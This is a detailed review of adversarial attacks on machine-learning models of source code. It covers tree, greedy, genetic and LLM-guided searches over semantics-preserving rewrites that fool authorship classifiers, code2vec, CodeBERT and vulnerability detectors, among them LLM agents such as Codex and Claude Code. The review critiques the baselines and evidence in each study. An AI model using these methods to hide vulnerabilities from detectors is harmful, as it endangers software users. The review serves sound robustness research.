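The programs came from the 2017 Google Code Jam, a programming contest. Quiring and colleagues selected 204 authors who had each solved the same eight problems, giving 1,632 C++ files averaging 74 lines. They formatted every file with the same tool so that neither the classifiers nor the attack could use layout. They then trained each classifier on seven problems and tested it on the eighth, rotating through all eight.

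One classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees by majority vote. It used both the words in the code and features of the syntax tree. The other was an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, which used only the words. Both classifiers are far smaller than present-day language models and have older designs.

| | Random forest | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 90.4% | 88.4% |
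| Untargeted success | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Targeted success, with sample files | 77.3% | 81.3% |
| Targeted success, without sample files | 71.2% | 69.1% |

The untargeted attack started from every program that the classifier had attributed correctly. Most successful attacks added, removed or changed fewer than five lines. For the targeted attack, Quiring and colleagues drew 20 authors at random and tried to pass off each one's programs as the work of each of the other 19, which gave 380 pairs with eight programs each. In one condition, the attack could copy variable and type names from two files by the target author. In the other, it had no such files and had to guess, using common names such as `i` and `j`.

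The same search works with a surrogate model. Quiring and colleagues trained a surrogate and a new target, both random forests, on separate sets of three files per author. The search queried only the surrogate and continued past its first success. It then tested the program with the highest surrogate score on the target. This targeted attack succeeded 52% of the time, and 79% of the programs that fooled the surrogate also fooled the target. The success rate is well below 77%, but the attack queries the target only once per program.

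### Which rewrites the search used

The 36 rewrites belong to five families. Control rewrites convert loops, split conditions and move blocks of code into new functions. Declaration rewrites change types and where variables are declared. API rewrites swap one library call for another, such as `cout` for `printf`. Template rewrites rename identifiers, add `#include` lines, add global declarations and introduce new names for types. The miscellaneous family mostly adds or removes braces and changes return statements.

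The table compares each family's share of the 36 rewrites with its share of the rewrites that the targeted attack used.

| Family | Rewrites | Share of the 36 | Share used, random forest | Share used, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5 | 13.9% | 8.43% | 9.72% |
| Declaration | 14 | 38.9% | 14.11% | 17.88% |
| API | 9 | 25.0% | 29.90% | 19.60% |
| Template | 4 | 11.1% | 38.42% | 48.04% |
| Miscellaneous | 4 | 11.1% | 9.15% | 4.76% |

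The attack used template rewrites about three and a half to four times as often as it would have by picking evenly among the 36 rewrites. It used control rewrites, which include the loop conversions, less often than even picking would have. This suggests that changes to names and declarations contributed much of the attack's effect, especially against the LSTM, which doesn't see the syntax tree. But the template family combines renaming with three rewrites that insert lines or new type names, so these figures don't isolate the effect of renaming.

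They also measure how much the transformations were used, not their effect on success. Quiring and colleagues write that all the transformations are necessary to reach these success rates, but they didn't rerun the attack with any family removed. Their closest test was running the attack without sample files, which lowered success by 6 percentage points for the random forest and 12 for the LSTM. The attack could still rename variables in that condition, so the drop reflects the value of knowing which names the other author prefers.

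In one published example, the attack made one contestant's program pass for another's without renaming any variables. It gave the type `double` a new name, turned a `for` loop into a `while` loop, moved a loop variable's declaration out of the loop's header, and replaced `cout` with `printf`. The imitated author tended to use `while` loops and C-style output. The example shows that a chain of four mostly structural rewrites can be enough, but Quiring and colleagues don't report how common such chains were.

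### Did the attack need a tree?

Quiring and colleagues objected to hill climbing because a single rewrite may leave the score unchanged, but they did not test this objection. They did not run hill climbing or random search as a control. They also did not count how often a single rewrite had no effect on the score, which would have shown how serious the problem was.

The objection is more convincing for the random forest than for the LSTM. A decision tree changes its vote only when a feature crosses a threshold, so a small edit may leave every vote unchanged. A neural network's output varies smoothly with its inputs, so a rewrite that changes those inputs will usually move the score at least a little. But even for the random forest, some programs were easy to attack. Quiring and colleagues found that a few changes, such as added `#include` lines, were often enough to mislead it, and a much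 simpler search might well have found those changes.

The 99% result shows that some chain of these rewrites worked on almost every program in the test, but not that such chains were hard to find. If one short chain in ten had fooled the classifier, random search would soon have found one and succeeded almost as often as tree search. With success rates near 99%, a comparison would also have needed to measure queries to show much advantage for a better search.

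Imitating a chosen author is a better test of a search method, because a random chain is much less likely to produce one particular wrong answer. Between 19% and 31% of imitation attempts failed. Without a second method, nobody can tell whether the search missed a working chain in these cases or whether none could be built from the 36 rewrites.

### A comparison with greedy search in 2021

Two years later, *A Practical Black-box Attack on Source Code Authorship Identification Classifiers* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2021) made a partial comparison between the tree-search attack and a new greedy attack. The greedy attack trains a neural surrogate whose inputs are counts of paths in the syntax tree. At each step, it works out which counts each available rewrite would raise or lower. It then uses the surrogate's gradients to judge whether those changes favour the desired wrong answer, adds up the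 results for each rewrite, and applies the one with the highest total.

The attack uses the gradient only to rank programs that the rewrites can produce, so it never has to turn a gradient into a program. The ranking is rough because the total reflects which counts go up or down but not by how much.

The table gives the share of programs that a random forest attributed wrongly when both attacks had access to its scores.

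| Authors | Aim | Tree search | Greedy with a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 204 | Untargeted | 88.79% | 90.13% |
| 204 | Targeted | 71.25% | 70.59% |
| 1,600 | Untargeted | 75.34% | 80.80% |
| 1,600 | Targeted | 55.10% | 64.66% |

Tree search and the greedy method were about equal with 204 authors, but the greedy method was ahead by 5 to 10 points with 1,600. In a second test, the attacker knew the target's design but not its scores, so both attacks relied on surrogates. The gaps were at most 3.2 points, and tree search was ahead in one of the four comparisons.

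These results suggest that finding the chains doesn't require a tree search, but they don't isolate the effect of the search. The greedy attack had 37 rewrites, and by Liu and colleagues' count only ten of them matched those of the tree search. The greedy attack's advantage with 1,600 authors could therefore come from better rewrites. Liu and colleagues also don't explain why the tree search reached only 88.79% untargeted success in their tests, compared with 99.2% in the original study. That gap is larger than any difference between the two methods in the table.

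This search also differs from the hill climbing that Quiring and colleagues rejected, because a surrogate's gradients can still rank the rewrites when the target's score stays the same. A direct test of their 2019 argument would compare hill climbing and tree search using the same 36 rewrites and the same number of queries.

Liu and colleagues ran a random control for their own method on 100 programs. Rewrites chosen at random misled the classifier 12.64% of the time, applying all the rewrites misled it 22.46% of the time, and Stunnix, a commercial tool that scrambles names, misled it 5.60% of the time. The greedy attack succeeded far more often in the main experiments, so guidance seems to matter a great deal. But the random control applied its rewrites without any feedback from the classifier. A stronger control would test many random chains and keep any that works, which would show whether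 the advantage comes from choosing rewrites well or from testing more programs.

The successful greedy chains were fairly long, typically 5 to 15 rewrites against three classifiers based on random forests and 5 to 20 against three that added a recurrent network. Liu and colleagues break down the rewrites by type for two of the classifiers, and control-flow rewrites were the least used against both. Renaming was the most used against the one that read only sequences of words. This is close to the 2019 pattern, although the figures again measure how often each type was used, not its effect.

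### Later versions of the tree search

*Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (2020) used the 2019 attack to test a defence that normalises programs, converting equivalent versions to a common form before classification. If normalisation undoes every rewrite in a chain, the classifier receives the same input as before the rewrites, so its score can't change and the tree search has nothing to guide it.

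*AdVulCode* (2023), in the journal *Electronics*, adapted tree search to attack vulnerability detectors for C and C++ code. The attack aims to make a detector classify vulnerable code as safe. It first lists alternative versions of each statement, made by applying 13 kinds of rewrite singly and in combination. The search then selects which statements to replace and which versions to use. Much of the chaining therefore happens within single statements, before the search starts.

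The rewrites are also smaller than those of 2019. *AdVulCode* replaces operators with equivalent ones, expresses an integer as a product, or adds a calculation that equals zero. It avoids larger changes to code structure to keep its edits small, so its results provide little evidence about loop conversion or statement reordering.

It changed the search in two ways. Each simulation tries three paths and keeps the one with the highest score, to reduce the effect of chance. The number of iterations before each move is twice the number of candidates. If each of the three paths takes one query, the search makes six queries per candidate at every move, about six times as many as a greedy search that tests each candidate once. With 45 candidates and five moves, that comes to 1,350 queries, against 215 for greedy search.

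*AdVulCode* presents these changes as improvements in efficiency but doesn't compare the modified search with the ordinary version or any other search. It compares its attack with ALERT, which renames identifiers.

| Detector | Input | *AdVulCode* | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SySeVR | Tokens from related statements | 16.48% | 0% |
| Benchmark | Tokens from a whole function | 27.92% | 26.82% |
| Devign | Graph of a function | 65.20% | 0% |

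SySeVR and Devign replace every name with a standard one such as `variable_0` before the model sees the code, so ALERT's renaming can't affect them. On the one detector that sees names, the advantage over ALERT was 1.1 percentage points. The average advantage of 27.59 points that *AdVulCode* reports therefore comes almost entirely from the two detectors that ALERT could not have fooled. The experiment gives good evidence that other rewrites get past a model that ignores names, but none about tree search. The percentages are shares of all the examples, including those the detector got wrong before any attack.

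Rewriting only the lines connected to the vulnerability worked much better than rewriting only the other lines, so an attacker can shorten the list of candidate sites without losing the most useful ones. Query time varied between models, and the attack was slow against Devign because it had to rebuild the graph for every candidate program.

More recent work has mostly applied tree search to code for other purposes. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes software engineering systems that use tree search to write programs, repair them and judge whether they are correct. *AdverMCTS* is adversarial in part, but it pits a search for code against a search for flaws in that code to produce better programs. Neither involves rewriting a correct program to fool a model.

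Newer attacks on code models use other search methods. *Auto-SPT* (2025) uses beam search. *Shield broken* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses greedy or genetic search against vulnerability detectors that include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. This attack receives only the detector's labels, so it has to estimate the detector's confidence indirectly. The 2019 tree search would need a similar estimate in that setting, because its averages and standard deviations would not distinguish between rewrites until a chain had succeeded.

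## Attack demonstrations using genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm works with complete chains from the start, unlike tree search. Software engineers have used genetic algorithms since the 1990s to generate test cases for ordinary programs, and by 2021 researchers had also used them to attack code models.

Most of these attacks insert code or rename variables. One exception is Zhang and colleagues' genetic algorithm, which also uses rewrites such as loop conversion and reordering, but it maximises the edit distance from the original program rather than the target model's error. Genetic search has therefore produced little evidence about rewrites that rearrange code.

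### From chain to genome

A genome is the list that the algorithm copies and edits. Each entry in a chain's genome specifies a rewrite, the site where it applies and, if the rewrite involves a random choice such as a new name, a seed for the random number generator. Storing the seed ensures that the same genome always produces the same program, so a chain that scored well once won't score badly the next time because of a different random choice.

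The algorithm starts from a population of random genomes and repeats these steps:

1. Fitness: it builds the program that each genome describes and queries the target model. The fitness might be the score of a wrong label, or the fall in the score of the right one.
2. Selection: it holds a tournament, drawing a few genomes at random and making the fittest a parent. Larger tournaments favour the best genomes more strongly.
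3. Crossover: two parents exchange some of their entries, which gives two children.
4. Mutation: it adds, removes or changes an entry in some of the children.
5. Replacement: the children take their parents' places or compete with them. With elitism, the best genomes found so far always stay in the population.

Tree search and greedy search have nothing like crossover. It can unite two useful rewrites that arose in different chains, but it can also separate rewrites that depend on each other. Suppose two chains for `passMargin` exchange everything after their first entry:

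| | First entry | Second entry | Third entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | Convert the loop | Swap `int i` with `int failed` | Invert the condition |
| Parent B | Insert a dead branch | Rename `passed` to `n1` | Invert the condition |
| Child 1 | Convert the loop | Rename `passed` to `n1` | Invert the condition |
| Child 2 | Insert a dead branch | Swap `int i` with `int failed` | Invert the condition |

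Child 1 works. Child 2's second rewrite can't be applied because Child 2 still has its `for` loop, so `int i = 0;` is not a separate statement that can be swapped with another.

An implementation can skip that entry, which leaves a chain of two rewrites. The idle entry stays in the genome and works again if a later crossover puts loop conversion in front of it. The implementation can instead apply the swap elsewhere, for example to `passed` and `failed`, but that rewrite was not tested in either parent. It can also discard the child before querying the model, although this makes long chains of dependent rewrites harder to evolve.

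Published attacks mostly avoid the problem through their choice of genome. Applis, Marang and Panichella (2023), in *Searching for Quality*, pair each rewrite with a node in the syntax tree of the original program, so an entry never refers to code that another rewrite has to create first. None of their rewrites deletes code either, so the node remains somewhere in the program. Like the 45-bit encoding of Zhang and colleagues, this genome can't represent a chain whose first rewrite creates a site for its second. Marang (2022), in *Guided Metamorphic Transformations for Testing the Robustness of Trained Code2Vec Models*, the master's thesis behind that study, used a genome that listed only the rewrites, not their sites. The search program applied them at random to each Java class when it scored the list.

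Genomes made of names never lose a site, because every variable keeps its own slot, but crossover can merge two variables into one. If one parent renames `a` to `x` and the other renames `b` to `x`, a child can inherit both changes, so an implementation has to check for duplicate names.

### One chain for a whole test set

Applis and colleagues attacked a published version of code2vec trained on more than 12 million Java methods. They used seven rewrites:

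- wrapping an expression in an `if (true)` statement
- wrapping an expression in the `else` branch of an `if (false)` statement
- wrapping an expression in a small function that returns it unchanged (an identity lambda)
- adding a neutral element, such as `+ 0` for a number
- adding an unused variable
- renaming a variable
- renaming a parameter

The first five are inserting rewrites and the last two are renamings. None rearranges existing code.

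Applis and colleagues measured fitness as the change in the model's F1, and their search appears to have evolved one list of rewrites to harm the model on average across the whole sample. They describe 14,000 runs, with separate runs for each of 350 programs. But most runs took around four hours, so 14,000 runs would take about 56,000 hours, and they report a total of about 400. They also write that their configuration changes every item in the test set, and they leave a genome with separate changes for each file to future work. An attack tailored to each program would presumably do more damage.

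The thesis and the paper used somewhat different settings:

| Setting | Thesis (2022) | Paper (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 267 methods in 30 files | 350 methods |
| Population | 10 | 10 |
| Tournament size | 4 | 4 |
| Rewrites in each starting chain | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Chance of mutation | 40% | 50% |
| Share of mutations that add rewrites | 70% | 80% |
| Generations without progress before stopping | 35 | 8 |
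| Time limit | 480 minutes | 360 minutes |

The paper's sample size is uncertain because the paper also mentions 350 files and 680 methods. In the paper's version, one type of mutation added one or more rewrites at once, up to 20 in the chain. Another deleted a single rewrite, to clear out those that contributed nothing. Parents competed with children for the ten places in the next generation.

The population was small because scoring ten chains took between 2 and 10 minutes. Reaching generation 14 means scoring about 150 chains, and each score requires a prediction for every method in the sample. With 350 methods, the search makes about 52,500 queries to find one chain.

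| Generation | F1, random rewrites | F1, genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 14 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Genetic search lowered F1 by ten points and random rewriting by three. By generation 14, a genetic run had about a 99% chance of beating a random-rewriting run.

The genetic algorithm and the random baseline had the same time limit. Selection, crossover and mutation took less than ten seconds, so nearly all the time went into querying the model, and both methods made roughly the same number of queries. The baseline is still weaker than it could be. The model's F1 under the random attack rose from 0.50 to 0.51 after the first generation, which couldn't happen if the figures were for the best chain found so far. The random method seems to have kept adding rewrites without selecting the ones that worked. The result is good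 evidence that selection helps, but it doesn't show that a genetic algorithm beats drawing 150 random chains and keeping the best.

Chain length might also explain part of the gap, since F1 fell nearly in proportion to the number of rewrites. Marang plotted F1 against the number of rewrites and found that evolved chains lowered it more than random chains of the same length. In those experiments, F1 fell from 0.598 to 0.572 with random rewrites and to 0.506 with evolved ones. The random chains had 5, 10 or 20 rewrites, and Marang doesn't report giving the random method as many attempts as the genetic one.

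### Did the predictions get worse?

Besides F1, which gives partial credit, the 2023 experiments recorded mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which depends on where the exact name appears in the model's list of guesses. The score is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. As the search lowered F1 from 0.50 to 0.40, MRR improved from 0.56 to 0.68.

Applis and colleagues explain this by the length of the predicted names. The correct names mostly had two to four parts and the original predictions two to six. After the rewrites, the model tended to predict shorter names, which are closer to the right length but less likely to earn partial credit. If this explanation is correct, some of the ten-point fall comes from how F1 scores short answers. The experiment doesn't include an attack success rate, which would have shown how many right answers became wrong.

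When the 2023 search tried to lower MRR directly, it did no better than random rewriting. Applis and colleagues suggest that this may be because the model's training used only F1 as its metric, though they also suspect a fault in the search. Marang's earlier thesis makes the first explanation doubtful, because the same kind of search on a published code2vec model lowered MRR from 0.531 to 0.445, while random rewriting lowered it to 0.472. The results may differ because the thesis runs stopped after 35 generations without progress, and the 2023 runs stopped after only eight.

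A search for rewrites that would raise F1 also failed. A list of rewrites that helps some methods tends to harm others, and a single list can't keep the benefit without the harm.

### Which rewrites survived selection

In the 2023 experiments, the `if (true)` wrapper and the identity lambda became the most common rewrites in the evolved chains, and variable renaming became the least common. Applis and colleagues attribute this to how the rewrites change the syntax tree, since code2vec takes a random sample of the paths through the tree as input. The wrapper adds six nodes and the lambda adds five, while renaming adds none. They conclude that the shape of the tree affects the model more than the content of its nodes.

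The ranking was not stable, however. In the thesis, the `if (false)` wrapper survived most often, and the `if (true)` wrapper appeared in few of the final chains. When Marang changed the fitness to the model's confidence in the correct name, `if (true)` became common and `if (false)` became rare. The two wrappers change the tree in similar ways, so the number of added nodes can't fully explain the difference. With ten runs for each measure, chance may account for some of it.

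Renaming was rare in both studies, but the design put it at a disadvantage. Neither genome stores the new name, so offspring could inherit the decision to rename a variable but not a name that had worked. In one of the thesis's examples, `increment` is randomly renamed `zoomedLucMusician`. Yefet and colleagues had used gradients to choose names that mislead the same type of model, and a random name is a much weaker attack. Renaming a variable a second time also adds nothing, whereas an expression can be wrapped repeatedly. These results therefore don't show that structural rewrites beat well-chosen names.

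### Evolving the contents of dead code

A search can also use a single rewrite and vary only the code it inserts. Ferretti and Saletta (2021), in *Deceiving neural source code classifiers*, did this with grammatical evolution. The genome is a list of integers, and a grammar defines how code can be built. At each choice, such as whether the next statement is a declaration or a function call, the next integer determines the option. Because every choice follows the grammar, crossover can't produce a syntax error.

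A change near the start of the list of integers affects how the grammar interprets the integers after it, so a small edit to the genome can still produce a very different program. For this reason, Saletta and Ferretti (2022), in *A Grammar-based Evolutionary Approach for Assessing Deep Neural Source Code Classifiers*, switched to a version with a separate list for each part of the grammar. They evolved 50 Python functions for 50 generations, using at most 2,550 queries per run, to push the output of CuBERT, a transformer trained on code, to chosen values. They generated the functions from scratch and had no behaviour to preserve, so they explored the model without attacking it in the sense used here.

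The 2021 attack targeted a convolutional neural network that reads a C function as tokens and detects one type of vulnerability, the classic buffer overflow, with 94% accuracy. Saletta's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence for Program Comprehension*, describes the set-up in detail. The attack placed an evolved snippet after the function's `return` statement, where it could never run, and used the network's output as the fitness. Each run lasted 33 generations and took less than a minute. Tournaments had three members, crossover always took place, and the mutation probability was 0.1.

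Every run that started from an existing function changed the network's answer, both from "vulnerable" to "safe" and the other way round. Saletta doesn't say how many functions that covers. In a further test, each function in the test set received a snippet that had evolved elsewhere to push the network towards the wrong answer for that function:

| Code added | Vulnerable functions missed | Safe functions flagged | Accuracy |
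|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 5% | 94% |
| Snippet evolved on its own | 49% | 32% | 67% |
| Snippet evolved inside a different function | 70% | 83% | 18% |

This reuse needs no new search, so an attacker could use a few queries on one function and apply the result to thousands of others. The evidence that these attacks can hide vulnerabilities has one inconsistency. When Saletta inserted only snippets meant to make code look safe, the reported error rates were identical to those for the unmodified programs, but the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.42 to 0.29.

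The experiments had no random baseline. A fair one would draw snippets from the same grammar, insert them in the same place and allow the same number of queries, which is unknown because the population size isn't reported. Every run succeeded, so the network is easy to fool with dead code, but without the baseline we can't tell whether evolution helped. The snippets also worked in other functions. This suggests that the network was reacting to something general, which random snippets might well contain too.

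### Names alone, and names against dead code

Some genetic attacks do not change the program's structure. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022) presents ALERT, whose genome is a list of variables and their replacements. For example, ⟨a: x, b: y⟩ means that `x` replaces `a` and `y` replaces `b`. ALERT tries a greedy search first and runs the genetic algorithm only on programs where that search fails. The population has as many members as the program has replaceable variables, and the algorithm reuses information from the greedy stage. The genetic stage's successes show what the extra search adds beyond greedy search, but attributing them to crossover and selection would require a comparison with random search on the same programs, using the same number of queries.

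Asgari and colleagues discuss five evolutionary attacks in their review. Two of them search over names alone. These are ALERT and an attack that also tries to change few names and keep them similar in meaning. The other three are the code2vec study, the 2021 dead-code attack and Apoem, which evolves several populations together and inserts function calls that never run.

*Evolutionary Approaches for Adversarial Attacks on Neural Source Code Classifiers* (Mercuri, Saletta and Ferretti, 2023) compares names and dead code most directly. It uses an evolution strategy, which has mutation and selection but no crossover. In each generation, the best µ programs produce λ mutated children, which replace them. The target network had the same design as the 2021 network but detected a broader class of memory errors. The search aimed to make it classify 1,133 vulnerable C functions as safe, with a predicted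 probability of vulnerability below 0.1, when anything below the threshold of 0.5 would have been enough.

One set of runs only renamed identifiers, and another only added blocks of dead code at the end of the function. The new names came from either about 450,000 English words or a list of about 30 terms, many related to security. The dead code was either harmless or would have introduced a flaw if it had run. In the table, "low" and "high" are mutation probabilities of 0.01 and 0.25, and the success rates come from the worst of three runs.

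| Change | Success, low | Success, high | Generations, low | Generations, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, English words | 96.1% | 100% | About 100 | 9 |
| Names, short list | 100% | 99.9% | 11 | 2 |
| Dead code, harmless | 90% | 99.5% | About 65 | About 13 |
| Dead code, flawed | 90% | 99.6% | About 75 | About 13 |

Renaming did at least as well as dead code. With English words and the high mutation rate, it fooled the network on every function, so structural rewrites could not have done better. The network was too weak a target to show whether dead code exposes weaknesses that renaming misses. A harder target or a strict limit on queries might have revealed a difference between the two methods.

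The chains of dead code were also short. Each mutation adds one block, so a program that reached the threshold in 13 generations had gained at most 13 blocks. The names `out_of_bounds` and `out_of_bounds_write` appeared most often in the successful programs from the short list. It seems odd that such names would make code look safe, and Mercuri and colleagues suggest the network picked up a bias from its training data.

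Mercuri and colleagues don't report µ or λ, so the number of queries is again unknown. They also don't say whether the network flagged all 1,133 functions before the attack. If it missed some, the true attack success rates would differ from those in the table. They had no random baseline, and their results suggest that one would have done well. With the short list and high mutation rate, two generations were enough, which left selection very little time to act.

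### A language model as the mutation operator

All these searches choose from rewrites, names or grammar rules that a person specified in advance. Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection*, use a large language model to invent the changes. Developers apply their defensive system, AntiAgent, to a JavaScript program before release so that attackers using AI agents find fewer of its vulnerabilities. The agents it targets include Codex and Claude Code, which search a whole repository, run code and test suspected vulnerabilities before reporting them.

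The search works on a collection of programs with known vulnerabilities. In each round, a language model rewrites one version of a program, using a record of which code the detection agent read and how it traced data flow. The system then runs the agent on the result. One score measures how much the change hindered the agent, and a second rewards new kinds of change, because language models otherwise tend to repeat the same few. The search does not use crossover. Changes accumulate along the branches of a tree, so the method also resembles the tree search of 2019.

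One example is `ua-parser-js`, a widely used library in which a long input can make a pattern match extremely slow. The rewritten code makes a cleaned copy of the input and never uses it. It also strips certain characters from the input, records them and later puts them back. Codex found the flaw in the original after 18 turns, but reported nothing after 56 turns on the rewritten version. Stripping and restoring preserve behaviour only together, so a crossover that passed on one without the other would break the program.

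AntiAgent turns successful changes into general rules and applies them to new programs without another search. A language model chooses which rule to use and adapts the rule's parameters, but can't write code at this stage. On 40 applications averaging about 37,000 lines, four agents found 52.0% to 60.7% fewer vulnerabilities after the rules were applied. Claude Code found every vulnerability in the original programs and 45% of them in the rewritten ones. The rewritten programs passed all of their projects' tests.

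These agents are much stronger targets than code2vec or a small convolutional network, so evolved rewrites that insert code can still work against current systems. AntiAgent reduced detection more for every agent than JS-Obfuscator, a conventional tool that renames identifiers, encodes strings and flattens control flow. But AntiAgent's insertions imitate security checks, so they may succeed mainly because of what they appear to mean rather than how they change the code's structure. The comparison with JS-Obfuscator also tests only the finished rules, not the search that found them. To measure the value of evolution, an experiment would have to compare it with unguided changes by the same language model, using an equal number of agent runs. That would require many model calls, since a single evaluation can take dozens of turns, while the earlier attacks needed one query.

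## Experiments that vary the length of the chain

In the genetic search on code2vec, F1 fell almost in proportion to the number of rewrites in the chain. But the search chose both how many rewrites to use and which ones, so the results don't separate the two effects. Fixing the length in advance gives a cleaner measure of its effect.

Longer chains can do more damage or be harder to find, and either can happen without the other. A complete experiment would therefore record, at each length, how far the model's performance falls and how many queries the search makes.

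### Chains of one and five rewrites

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared two chain lengths in 2020. Their attack, the k-adversary, uses eight rewrites. Three of them rename local variables, parameters or fields. The other five add a print statement, add a dead branch, wrap code in a try/catch block, replace a Boolean constant with an equivalent expression, and unroll a `while` loop by one step. None reorders statements or converts one type of loop into another.

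The attack settles the structure of the program first and leaves holes for the names and strings. If the chain adds a print statement and a dead branch to `passMargin` and then renames `passed`, the result is:

```java
int passMargin(int[] scores, int limit) {
    System.out.println("HOLE_1");
    if (false) { int HOLE_2 = 0; }
    int HOLE_3 = 0;
    int failed = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < scores.length; i++) {
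        if (scores[i] >= limit) HOLE_3++;
        else failed++;
    }
    return HOLE_3 - failed;
}
```

The attack fills the holes either at random or with words that should raise the loss most according to its gradient, much as Yefet and colleagues choose variable names. A gradient predicts the effect of a small change, but replacing a word is a large change, so another word might raise the loss more.

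For k = 1, the attack can try all eight rewrites on each program and keep the most damaging one. For k = 5, it chose from only the ten random chains. Because the numbers of candidates are similar, the difference in damage mostly reflects the length of the chains.

The table shows the results for the token-based model, seq2seq, when it predicted the names of Java functions from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of open-source code.

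| Attack | F1 | Fall from the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 | |
| One rewrite, words chosen by gradient | 17.2 | 15.1 |
| Five rewrites, words chosen at random | 15.9 | 16.4 |
| Five rewrites, words chosen by gradient | 9.8 | 22.5 |

With words chosen using gradients, the first rewrite lowered the model's score by 15.1 points, about two thirds of the total drop after five rewrites. The next four lowered it by another 7.4 points, an average of 1.85 each.

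This comparison exaggerates how quickly the returns diminish, because the single rewrite was the best of all eight for each program, while the chains of five were random draws from a far larger set. A search that added the best rewrite at each step would probably have gained more than 1.85 points per rewrite. The average also doesn't show which of the added rewrites did the extra damage. Nearly all of it could have come from the second, or from the fifth.

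The choice of words mattered about as much as the length. At k = 5, choosing words by gradient instead of at random lowered F1 by 6.1 points, while adding four rewrites lowered it by 7.4. Across the models and datasets, one rewrite with well-chosen words often did more damage than five with random words. On CodeSearchNet Java, however, five rewrites with random words did slightly more damage, with an F1 of 15.9 against 17.2.

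### What ten random chains can find

Long chains could be more harmful because the damage each rewrite would do alone adds up, or because several rewrites together expose a weakness that none of them exposes alone. The unrolled `while` loop is an example of the second, since it harmed seq2seq only in combination with other rewrites.

Random sampling at k = 5 finds small combinations reliably but usually misses large ones. Suppose each of the five places in a chain is equally likely to hold any of the eight rewrites. A particular rewrite then has a 99.9% chance of appearing in at least one of the ten chains. The chance that at least one chain contains a particular pair is 91%, and for a particular group of three it is 56%. For a particular group of five, it is only 3.6%, even if the order doesn't matter.

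The ten chains therefore almost certainly included the strongest single rewrite in combination with various others. If seq2seq had weaknesses that appear only when five specific rewrites act together, this experiment would probably have missed them. The extra 7.4 points most likely came from the accumulated damage of individual rewrites and from combinations of a few rewrites.

Many of the chains also had fewer effective steps than their nominal length. Five random draws from eight kinds of rewrite contain 3.9 different kinds on average, and a repeat, such as a second renaming, may achieve little. Some rewrites have no site in a given program. `passMargin` has no `while` loop, Boolean constant or field, so three of the eight leave it unchanged unless an earlier rewrite creates a site. On average, only a little over three steps in a random chain of five would change it. Other sets of rewrites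 have this problem to a lesser degree. When *Auto-SPT* tested its newly designed rewrites on 1,000 programs, some applied to only a small share of the programs, but every program had sites for at least nine of the rewrites.

### Training against single rewrites

If long chains exploit the same weaknesses as single rewrites, a model that learns to resist single rewrites should also resist long chains. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this with adversarial training, in which the model learns from the rewritten programs that currently give it the most trouble. In symbols, training looks for weights w that minimise

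the average over training examples (x, y) of max L(w, q(x), y),

where the maximum is over the chains q that the attack may use and L is the loss. Searching for a bad chain of five for every example at every stage of training would be slow, so the attack used in training had k = 1.

A seq2seq model trained this way had an F1 of 37.8 on unmodified code and 29.7 against chains of five rewrites. It lost about a fifth of its score, while the ordinary model in the table above lost about 70%. Proportional losses are the fairer comparison because the two models started from different scores.

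This result is the study's best evidence that chains of five mostly accumulate known weaknesses. If the chains had depended on weaknesses that no single rewrite touches, training on single rewrites would have given little protection. The fall of 8.1 points includes any damage a single rewrite can still do to the trained model, so the extra length of the sampled chains accounts for at most 8.1 points.

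This inference isn't certain, though, because training against single rewrites might have taught the model to rely less on names and more on the rest of the program. That would also protect it from combinations of rewrites, even if those combinations exposed a new weakness in the original model. The trained model was also tested only on random chains. A search designed to find chains that fool it might have found the rare combinations that ten random draws are likely to miss.

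In the 2022 version of the study, adversarial training beat data augmentation, which also trains on rewritten programs but doesn't select the most damaging ones, in every evaluation. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also found that code2seq, which takes paths through the syntax tree as input, was harder to make robust than seq2seq, though it was the more advanced model at the time. Training on single rewrites may therefore have protected seq2seq unusually well.

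### Up to ten rewrites against CodeBERT

A 2021 study, described in Applis (2024), *Tool-Driven Quality Assurance for Functional Programming and Machine Learning*, applied 1, 5 or 10 rewrites to each program, chosen at random without any search, and then used CodeBERT to summarise the result. Each chain used either a single type of rewrite or a mixture of renaming and adding unused variables.

| Rewrites per program | Summaries that changed | Increase per added rewrite |
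|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 29.7 points |
| 5 | 49.3% | 4.9 points |
| 10 | 54.4% | 1.0 point |

Adding rewrites brings sharply diminishing returns. Nearly half of the summaries were unchanged after ten rewrites. If every rewrite had an independent 29.7% chance of changing the summary, five would change 83% of the summaries and ten would change 97%. CodeBERT seems to be fragile on only some functions, and once the summaries of those functions have changed, further rewrites of the same type have little effect.

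A changed summary isn't necessarily a worse one. With a single rewrite, the BLEU-4 score changed for only 20.9% of the programs, so some of the new summaries were just as close to the reference. The average BLEU-4 scores, here on a scale from 0 to 100, show how much the quality fell:

| Rewrite | Language | None | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `if (true)` wrapper | Java | 18.0 | 17.6 | 17.4 | 17.4 |
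| Neutral element, such as `+ 0` | Java | 18.0 | 17.7 | 17.6 | 17.5 |
| Random names and unused variables | Java | 18.0 | 17.2 | 16.8 | 16.7 |
| `if (true)` wrapper | Python | 17.0 | 17.1 | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Neutral element, such as `+ 0` | Python | 17.0 | 16.5 | 14.6 | 13.6 |
| Random names and unused variables | Python | 17.0 | 16.4 | 15.1 | 14.1 |

In Java, the first rewrite caused most of the drop in score, and the curves are nearly flat after the fifth. In Python, each of the first five neutral elements lowered the score by about half a point, and the score was still falling between the fifth and the tenth. The same model family and the same rewrite can therefore give very different curves in two languages, and a result at one length does not reliably predict the result at another.

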